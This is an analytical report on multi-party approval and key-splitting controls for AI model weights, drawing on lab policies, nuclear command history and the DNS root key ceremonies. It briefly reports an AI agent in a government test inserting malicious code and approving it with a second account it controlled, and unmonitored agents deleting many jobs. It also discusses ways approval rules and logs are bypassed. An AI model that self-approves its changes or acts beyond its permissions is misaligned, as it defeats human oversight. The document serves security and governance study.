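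### Sagan's warning about adding people

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less safe. The paper describes three ways this can happen, all of which could also affect approvers.

One risk of adding guards or approvers is that any of them might be working for the attackers. Similarly, a second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. For approvers, this risk depends mostly on the size of the pool. If 1% of staff are corrupt and any two approvers are enough, a pool of 20 has a 1.7% chance of containing at least two corrupt people, against 0.1% for a pool of five. Requiring more approvals from the same pool lowers the risk.

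Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, though the case can't show that fewer would have caught the error.

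In the running example, one careful approver misses 10% of bad requests. Shirking cancels the benefit of adding a second, independent approver if each of the two misses about 32%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even point falls to about 17%. Slipping from 10% to 17% is a small loss of attention for someone who knows that a trusted colleague is also signing.

The third mechanism is overconfidence, which Sagan calls overcompensation. People who feel safer take more risks. An engineer might submit a doubtful request, assuming the approvers will catch anything serious. Swain and Guttmann considered a version of this worry and thought it would rarely, if ever, outweigh the benefit of a check. Their estimates support this view, at least for a careful checker. A checker who catches 90% of errors makes things worse only if the person under review starts making more than ten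 times as many. A checker who catches only half makes things worse once errors more than double.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends heavily on the assumed strength of these effects. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. Protection then rose well above Sagan's peak and declined slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. No public data show which curve is right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test real guards.

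Bunn also argued that adding people can make each person more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. An approver may likewise find it easier to refuse a powerful colleague when others are likely to refuse too. More staff can also make a two-person rule possible. Bunn accepted Sagan's general point that guards affect one another, and added that rushed hiring can mean weaker background checks and less training.

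*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) discusses other critics, who thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls or doubted that extra guards are redundant at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. The second objection applies less to approvers, because each of them can refuse a request alone. Of the three mechanisms Ghaffarzadegan simulated, only common error was enough on its own to make security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from common errors worse, while overconfidence left the system closer to a point where a common error could tip it over. Security recovered in the model when the ability to supervise guards grew along with their number. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but its inputs are assumptions, so it can't show how strong the effects are in real organizations.

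Given this dispute, a lab has little reason to require more than two approvers for ordinary sensitive requests, or more than three of five for decisions it can't undo. The calculated gains from stricter rules are small, and they depend on people staying as careful in a large group as in a small one. Norman also objects that the most dedicated workers will get around any safeguard that stops them from finishing their work.

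### Several people to start, one to stop

The same reasoning supports requiring fewer people to agree to stop a training run than to start one. A wrongly approved start may produce a model that someone copies, while a mistaken pause usually wastes only some computing time, since the run can resume from a saved copy. People also notice different things. Suppose five people can see a training run, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a problem. The chance of a stop is 83% if any one of them can stop the run, but 16% if three must agree.

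A nuclear arsenal can't make stopping this easy, so other launch centers can override one that tries to cancel a Minuteman launch. A lab rarely needs a training run to finish on a particular day, so it can give a single objection more weight. It should also write down who has the power to stop what. Wellerstein argues that an informal veto may be the worst arrangement, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work.

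When any one person can stop a run, that person can obstruct everyone else. Suppose 200 employees can each stop a run, and each does so by mistake once a year. The lab loses 200 hours, or about 2% of the year, if each stop lasts an hour, and more than half the year if each lasts a day. A saboteur or an employee with a grudge could do more damage by stopping runs repeatedly.

A time limit would solve most of this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would require more senior approval for pauses longer than about an hour. But if that approval must come from the chief executive, an employee who objects to something the chief executive wants can delay it by only about an hour. A better rule would let any two of the five approvers extend a stop for a few days while all five look at the evidence, so that keeping a run stopped takes fewer people than starting it did. If nobody extends the stop, the run resumes,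 and the same person can't stop it again for the same reason without a colleague's support.

After a stop, training may resume automatically because someone else can still stop the run later. Published model weights can't be recalled, so a stop on publishing them should cancel the approval and send the request back for a new vote.

The lab also has to decide in advance what counts as a stop. Switching off the software that monitors AI agents or halting an urgent security fix leaves the lab less safe, so acts like these should need as many approvals as a start.

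## Requiring two people for access to model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described rules that require a colleague's approval before an employee can access the weights of a valuable model. Labs have published more about this form of multi-party authorization than about any other. It protects reasonably well against a hacker with one stolen account or an employee acting alone. It protects much less against two employees who cooperate, or an executive who can give both of them orders.

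### How a request works

Suppose an engineer needs a new model's weights to find out why it fails on one type of chip. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the engineer first signs in with a physical security key, which someone with only a stolen password would not have. The engineer then gives a reason for the request, and a second person has to authorize each request when it is made. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

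OpenAI enforces this rule through an internal service called AccessManager, according to its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Each resource has a policy that determines who may approve access to it. Storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one party, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give an engineer the resource they searched for. Narrow roles matter because an approver who grants a broad one allows much more access than the stated reason covers.

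If approvals didn't expire, an engineer who needed the weights once in March could still copy them in December without new approval. Expiry also makes the log more useful. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software looks for unusual activity. If every legitimate access follows a recent approval, an access without one stands out.

The procedure is weaker than two-person control in a missile silo, where both officers are present when the action is carried out. A lab's approver agrees to a colleague's access, but neither company describes the approver watching what the colleague does with it. An engineer who was properly approved for a legitimate reason could still copy the weights before the permission expires.

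Anthropic's limits on outgoing data cover part of that gap. The weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, so a cap on how fast data can leave the secure environment makes copying them slow and easy to notice. The table shows how long it would take to move a 5-terabyte model at three made-up speeds. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which engineers often do to make models cheaper to run.

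| Cap on outgoing data | Amount that can leave in one hour | Time to move 5 terabytes | Time after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 4.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 450 gigabytes | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 45 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |

At the lowest speed, a thief would need more than a hundred one-hour permissions to copy the weights, or 28 after compression. Unlike an approval rule, the cap also works when the requester and the approver are both dishonest. But Anthropic called its caps preliminary in 2025 and expected to lower them over time. A lab that serves its models from other companies' data centers also needs an approved way to send out a full set of weights, and a thief could try to use it.

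### From a proposal to a standard control

Anthropic called for this kind of rule in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. It proposed that nobody at a lab should have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even young labs had the resources to do this.

In May 2025, Anthropic put two-party authorization for model weights into effect as one of more than 100 new security controls introduced when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. Anthropic described two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations and the cap on outgoing data as more unusual. Both remain among the ten notable controls listed in its risk reports of February and August 2026. Some of the others tighten the same procedure.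 For example, privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and requests from outside approved network locations fail even with valid credentials.

Between those two dates, RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which gave labs a common scale of five security levels, each based on the attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 covers the operations their states care about most.

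RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but they differ in how they treat insiders, which matters most for a two-person rule. Reducing the risk from insiders is a main goal of RAND's level 3, while Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the most access.

Labs' safety policies now use RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, makes an industry-wide recommendation that developers whose AI could automate AI research have security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this recommendation alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, also matches dangerous capabilities to RAND levels.

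Other labs have published less about who can access the weights. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would restrict its riskiest models to a small group of staff, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) claims security good enough to stop a motivated thief who lacks state backing. Neither specifies who must approve a request for access. OpenAI said its 2024 account described a system that would change.

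California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law lets each developer choose the controls, so a lab could comply without requiring a second person's approval.

### The people Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, promised strong protection against thieves without state backing, but made an exception for "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines the term by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Insiders with no access to those systems are classed as basic.

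Anyone who can request access under the two-person rule is therefore a sophisticated insider. This includes the ordinary engineer with the faulty chip, and also the colleague who approves the request, if that colleague could have requested access too. The rule makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic has never claimed that it makes theft unlikely.

Anthropic kept the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report, explaining that defending against such people would require more investment in security than it had yet made. Its August report keeps it too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic added in August that no leading AI developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because stealing the weights becomes more attractive each time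 it closes off a legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities.

Outsiders can't tell how well the two-person rule works even within its scope. In the February report, Anthropic removed a note on the rule from its list of ten controls for safety reasons. In the August report, it removed caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. Withholding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether an exception is small or large.

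### Weights on other companies' computers

Copies of Anthropic's model weights sit on machines in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that this arrangement broke Anthropic's own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at a cloud company ordered such a team to take the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines, alter the access records and probably read the weights out of memory. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

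Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Clinton later told Habryka that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that cloud companies have teams assigned to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft.

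Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed partly over the meaning of "insiders." Habryka and several people Habryka consulted took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky included people elsewhere with authorized access, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka guessed that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 most readers would expect. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer. The February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders as "insiders" with certain access, so it remains unclear whether cloud staff count.

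Habryka's scenario may be unlikely, but Anthropic's approvers have no authority over someone at another company who can reach the machine. They can refuse requests from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for model deployments. Those controls depend on the partner's employees, who would face the same difficulty as Anthropic's employees if their own executive gave the order. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs would reduce this dependence.

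Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers to its safety roadmap in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own. The target date is July 2027. The company has also tested running its main work on networks cut off from the internet. In May it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

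### Getting past the second person

Exceptions are the simplest way around an approval rule. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that allowing them is sometimes vital for research, with other safeguards to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps when it introduced the ASL-3 controls. Neither company has published how many people are exempt, or from what. In August, Anthropic disclosed that agents had run unmonitored. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log had started them, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The incident suggests that exempt employees can include people with very sensitive access.

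A log can fail in the same way. For eleven months, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors' conversations, and The Next Web reports that it also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Staff had to search the raw transcripts for misuse. A lab should therefore make sure that whoever can waive a second approval can't also stop the log from recording the waiver.

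The software also checks accounts rather than people. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. This would be much harder at a lab, which ties accounts to employees and security keys, than on an open-source project, where anyone can register an account. But AI agents now make requests inside labs too, so an approval rule has to require that the second account is controlled by a person other than the one behind the first.

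xAI gave a plainer example of a review that people could avoid. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and had got around the company's code review. It promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Three months earlier, a senior xAI engineer had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

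Neither incident involved Grok's weights. Requiring even ten approvals to access them would not have prevented the changes, because a few sentences of instructions were enough to alter what millions of users saw. The incidents became public because users noticed the replies, and an edit with subtler effects might have stayed in place for much longer.

### Using a model without taking it

The weights matter most to someone who wants to retrain a model or run it without the lab's monitoring. Someone who only wants the model's help can use it over the network, as some contractors did at Anthropic. The contractors, who worked for companies that label training data, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models beyond their assigned work.

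One of those was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. It was accessible for about two weeks and ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, cut off access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data, and the contractors never entered the company's main systems.

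The two-person rule for weights worked here in that the weights were not moved, but it did not affect what the contractors did. A lab's separate rule for using models with reduced filters should therefore cover vendors' platforms as well as the lab's own, and each user's approval should expire, as permissions to access weights do. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its February report had not considered its human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

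### When the chief executive asks

A chief executive who wants a private copy of the weights can have one engineer request access and another approve it. Every step of the procedure then succeeds, from the security key check to the expiry of access, and the log records a routine request by an engineer.

The request form could at least record on whose behalf the engineer is asking. To hide an executive's involvement, the engineer would then have to lie in writing, which many people will refuse to do even for a boss. The record would also give approvers a reason to look harder at requests with an unusual origin.

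The executive could also change who approves. At OpenAI, a policy determines which people AccessManager sends requests to, so whoever controls the policy effectively controls the approvals. OpenAI requires several parties to approve code before it goes into the systems that manage its research computers, and Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code. Under these rules, an executive would need help to rewrite the software secretly. But the helpers would again be employees, and the executive might be able to change the policy openly instead.

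Anthropic's 2026 policy promises to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are, but allows the company to change the specific measures, with updates in its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval to most of those reports. The original policy had stronger consequences for falling short. It committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

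Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research, developers should stop staff "up to and including the company's CEO" from getting around rules on internal use, but the company says it can't commit to this on its own. For the same stage, it plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems. Anthropic aims to have those records by January 2027 and thinks its AI could reach the threshold in early 2027. The records would help detect misuse by an executive if someone the executive can't dismiss reads them.

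Under the existing controls, an executive who takes the weights still risks being found out. At least two other people would have to know, and the security staff who read the logs may bring that to three or four. If each of four people had an independent 10% chance of telling someone outside the lab, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. With only two, it would be 19%. Either risk might deter an executive who fears exposure, but neither the second approval nor the expiry would physically stop the copying.

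## Splitting keys so that nobody can act alone

An administrator with enough control over the machines can switch off an approval rule that exists only in software.

Encryption can close that gap. If a lab encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people, an administrator who switches off the program or waives the rule gets only scrambled data, because they still don't have the key. This works very well for small secrets that people rarely use, but less well for model weights, which a lab uses all day.

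### How to split a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

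Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of locks. To split a secret so that any two of three people can recover it, a dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can work out the line from their points and see where it crosses the axis, but one person can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

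Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so that 14 becomes 3. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10 and gets 3. The line is

y = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

and the three shares are:

- x = 1: 5 + 3 = 8, so the first share is (1, 8)
- x = 2: 5 + 6 = 11, which becomes 0, so the second share is (2, 0)
- x = 3: 5 + 9 = 14, which becomes 3, so the third share is (3, 3)

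The first two holders can recover the secret. Between their points, x rises by 1 and y changes by −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from (1, 8) to x = 0 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third holders get the same answer. Between their points, x rises by 2 and y changes by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If it were 9, the slope would have to be 10, because 9 + 10 = 19, which becomes 8. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help. This depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative slopes, the first holder would know that the secret was at most 8.

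A rule that needs k people uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients instead of a line. Real systems also use a prime far larger than 11. Shamir suggests choosing n = 2k − 1, as in 3-of-5. The holders can then recover the key after losing any two shares, but a thief who steals two of the remaining three cannot recover it.

The method enforces whatever distribution of shares the lab chooses, even one that lets a person act alone. In Shamir's example, signing a company check takes any three shares. Ordinary executives get one share each, vice-presidents get two and the president gets three, so the president can sign alone. Someone judging a lab's 3-of-5 rule should therefore ask how many shares each person holds.

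The dealer also has the whole secret, and so does any machine that reassembles it. In Shamir's example, a check-signing machine accepts three cards, rebuilds the key, signs and destroys the key. Someone who altered the machine to keep a copy of the key would need no approvals after the first check. Cryptographers have since developed threshold signatures, which let holders sign jointly without rebuilding the key.

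### The internet's root key

The best-documented split-key system protects the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Operators sign its records so that computers can detect forgeries, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the top level, the root. IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, manages that key for the nonprofit ICANN.

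Davies (2020), writing as head of IANA, describes the arrangement in *Root KSK Management in 2020*. Two guarded facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, each keep the key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) divides control as follows.

| Who | What they hold | How many must take part |
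|---|---|---|
| Seven crypto officers for each facility | Keys to safe deposit boxes inside the facility, where the cards that activate the hardware are stored | 3 of 7, to use the root key |
| Seven recovery share holders | Shares of the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7, to restore a backup if all the hardware fails |
| Staff | The buildings, the safes, the hardware and the encrypted backups | Several staff roles at each ceremony |

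The officers and share holders can't be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that runs IANA, or Verisign, which maintains the root records. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 of them and 12 backups. The 21 come from countries including Tanzania, Chile and Sweden.

About four times a year, enough officers travel to one of the facilities for a key-signing ceremony. They insert their cards one at a time and must stay for as long as the hardware is active. The policy publishes the PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every card. Security depends on the locked boxes and the people in the room rather than on the PIN. The eight zeros that Blair described on the Minuteman panels were a weakness because the code was supposed to provide the security.

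Participants in IANA's root key ceremonies follow a script that lists every step, while outside witnesses watch and IANA streams the event live. Anyone taking part can object. At *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), held in Culpeper on November 12, they signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA then posted the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system, so an outsider can compare the log with the script.

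Each ceremony also grants power only temporarily. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days, and none may normally expire more than 180 days ahead. Someone who corrupted one ceremony would have to corrupt another within months to keep that power. IANA (2026) announced that the root key had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

A lab can copy much of this, but it faces a harder problem. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace a key once it knows the key has been stolen. Replacement is slow, since computers around the world have to start trusting the new key, but it works. IANA first did it in 2018. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the root switched to another new key on October 11, 2026, and some systems were reportedly affected. The old key will be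 revoked in January 2027. A lab can't recover from theft this way, because re-encrypting its weights doesn't affect a copy that a thief already has. It needs controls that prevent access as well as reveal it.

### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff at El Segundo were replacing a safe's lock with a newer model. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, and set off some of its defenses against burglars. According to The Register (2020), IANA's staff guarded the room in shifts. They also risked losing their quorum, because the officers had flights home.

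A faulty safe lock delayed the ceremony by four days, the first delay in ten years. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the fault didn't endanger the safe's contents, which is how a lock should fail. Enough officers had come, but they couldn't sign on time because they all depended on one safe. A lab that calculates only how often it can assemble three of five people will miss failures like this.

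The pandemic made the next ceremony, in April, harder to hold. Spreading the roles around the world protects the key from collusion, but Davies calls it "basically your worst enemy" in such a crisis. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its subsidiary, and the normal rule bars staff of either from being officers. The outside officers joined by video and could interrupt.

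IANA got approval from ICANN's board first and signed nine months of material instead of three so that it wouldn't need another ceremony soon. It released the signatures three months at a time. The facilities had always allowed for a ceremony without enough officers, but Davies admits that nobody had clearly defined what would justify one.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) describes how staff can act without the required quorum of officers in an emergency. If officers can't attend a key ceremony and the current signatures would expire before a rescheduled one, staff film the event, write statements of what they did and, if they can't get the officers' physical keys, drill open the safe deposit boxes. If neither facility is accessible, they create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. The protection against misuse is that drilling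 a box leaves damage and that many people expect to see the footage.

### Locks that the military did not control

IANA's staff designed the lock that restrains them. The US military had one imposed on it.

Around 1960, American nuclear weapons were loaded on aircraft at allied airfields, ready to fly, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, quotes a report by President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that the only sign of US control at one airfield was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, but one of the visiting Americans said to shoot the bomb instead.

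*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which President Kennedy signed in June 1962, ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. Each link is a coded lock inside the weapon, which can't be armed without a code that higher authorities keep.

The military strongly opposed the locks. According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied them, officers resented the idea that the US military couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The engineers renamed the devices from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links to make them sound less restrictive. Even so, deployment was slow. Work on the locks began in about 1961, and Anderson writes that twenty years later about half the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks.

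If Blair is right that the Minuteman launch code was set to eight zeros, the case shows how an organization can accept a lock and then defeat it. An engineer at a lab who dislikes waiting for key holders might do the same by keeping an unencrypted copy of the weights or the key in case of trouble. A reviewer should spend more time looking for spare copies than examining the key-splitting scheme.

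The fear about reliability was reasonable, though. Britain worried that a submarine commander who depended on codes from Washington might be unable to fire if an attack killed the president and every successor. British submarines instead carry the arming material in safes that the officers control, along with a letter from the prime minister. Anderson describes another solution, secret sharing, which lets different combinations of people unlock a weapon, such as two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals.

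A lab has much less need for such reliability and can tolerate a lock that sometimes stays shut for a few days.

### Why weights are harder to lock up

The root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key, about the size of a short text message. Hardware modules use it for a few hours a year, and the data is brought to the key. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and chips have to read them to produce every answer. A lab with millions of users therefore keeps readable copies in the memory of thousands of chips all day. Splitting the key that encrypts the weights protects only the copies in storage.

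Asking the key holders to approve every use wouldn't work either. If 1,000 servers each loaded the model once a month, there would be about 33 requests a day, and a 3-of-5 rule would require 100 approvals a day. The holders would soon approve without looking, or an engineer would leave the rebuilt key on a server to save time, and the key would no longer be split.

Training leaves another gap because new weights start out readable on the training machines, which repeatedly save copies of them. An engineer could take a copy long before anyone encrypts the finished model. The machines can close part of this gap by encrypting each copy with a public key, which can't decrypt it, but the current weights must stay readable while training continues.

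Cryptographic methods can also compute on split data without recombining it, but the extra computation makes them impractical for a leading model. The remaining option is for approvers to decide which programs may use the weights, and on which machines, and to have hardware enforce that decision every time.

### Letting hardware release the key

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look into. Hardware attestation lets others verify what program an enclave is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature before sending the enclave anything sensitive.

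In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells such protected computing, released a standard for doing this with model weights, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the steps:

1. The program that needs the weights asks a key broker, the service that gives out the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once. This stops an attacker from reusing an old proof.
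2. The processor, and the AI chip where the conditions require it, sign a statement that combines the challenge, the program's fingerprint and a transport key for that launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the chips' certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the conditions that the model's builder signed, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it. Otherwise it sends no key.

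OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of AI chips. A lab that passes them knows that the code follows the specification, but still has to test the machines it plans to use.

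Even real attestation can't show whether an attacker has extracted the chip's secret key, because the attacker's signatures would look the same as the chip's. Researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware. This risk matters most for the copies of Anthropic's weights in other companies' data centers, where the people an enclave is supposed to keep out have physical access to the machine.

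OPAQUE designed the standard to protect a model's builder from its customers, so the builder sets the conditions. Restraining a lab's own leaders would require several people to share control of those conditions. The lab could require signatures from three of five approvers before the broker accepts a new program's fingerprint. The broker would need the same protection as the weights, because someone who controls it can get the key.

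The approvers would also need to know what program a fingerprint stands for, because the string of characters doesn't show what the program does. Cryptocurrency thieves have already tricked several key holders into signing disguised transactions. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. When builds are reproducible like this, an approver can read the source code, have someone outside the requester's team build it, and check that the fingerprints match.

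### When a lab and a government both hold a veto

Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, have tried an arrangement in which neither side could act alone. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The institute wanted to test a model on biology questions without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted the test done without showing the institute the model's weights.

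In one test, the model and the questions were placed in a secure enclave. Each side could approve or deny every computation, and the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved. Anthropic could read that code but not the questions. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

Nothing in the trial was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Beers and Toner say the basic research problems are solved, but the largest models will need significant engineering work.

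The institute's veto also covered only the copy in the enclave. In a real test, Anthropic would still have its weights on its own computers and could use them without asking anyone. An outside veto would bind the lab only if every usable copy, including those its researchers use every day, were in an enclave that checks for the outsider's approval.

### Splitting a model among countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries develop AGI together, with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree.

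Splitting the keys is meant to restrain the strongest member. Half the data centers would be in the United States, and Forethought worries that the US could seize full control of them once the project had built AGI. With the keys split, the US couldn't open the stored weights without five other founders.

The split would also give the US less power than its share of the project's votes would. With 52% of the votes, it could block any decision that needs two-thirds. But each founder counts equally toward decryption, so six of the other eight could open the weights without the US, and any four founders could keep them closed. The countries would have to decide which rule prevails if they voted against releasing a model that six of them could decrypt.

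Forethought attaches the condition "if technically feasible." A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method or something similar. Splitting a secret this way is feasible now. Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret, so splitting a 5-terabyte model directly among nine countries would give each of them 5 terabytes. The project could instead encrypt the model and split only the short key.

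Controlling the weights is harder after six countries agree to unlock them, because the chips that use them need readable copies, and half of those chips would be on American soil. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the data centers. It concedes that the US might not accept this, and mentions a milder version in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A kill switch could stop the US from running the model in those data centers, but not from using a copy it had already moved elsewhere.

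The proposal is a work-in-progress note that its author doesn't plan to develop further. The author has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable.

### Lost shares, departing holders and emergencies

A split key can be lost as well as stolen. Suppose a lab uses a 3-of-5 rule and each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in any year, through a broken device, a forgotten password or death. If nobody checks, there is a 32% chance that at least three shares will be gone after ten years, making the key unrecoverable. If the lab checks once a year and replaces any missing shares, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%.

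IANA makes its recovery share holders prove every year that they still have their shares, and has separate procedures for losing two to four shares and for losing more than four. Its hardware also contains the key, so IANA would lose the key only if the shares were lost and all the hardware failed. It could then create a new root key. A lab that lost the only key to its only copy of a model would have to train the model again, which gives it a strong incentive to keep a spare key. Having more share holders, in different places, is a safer way to guard against loss than keeping a spare key that one person can use.

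Holders also leave, and 17 of the 21 positions that IANA filled in 2010 have changed hands at least once. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held a recovery share until his death in 2021, and David Lawrence took over the position in 2022. In between, the other six holders were still enough to meet the 5-of-7 quorum.

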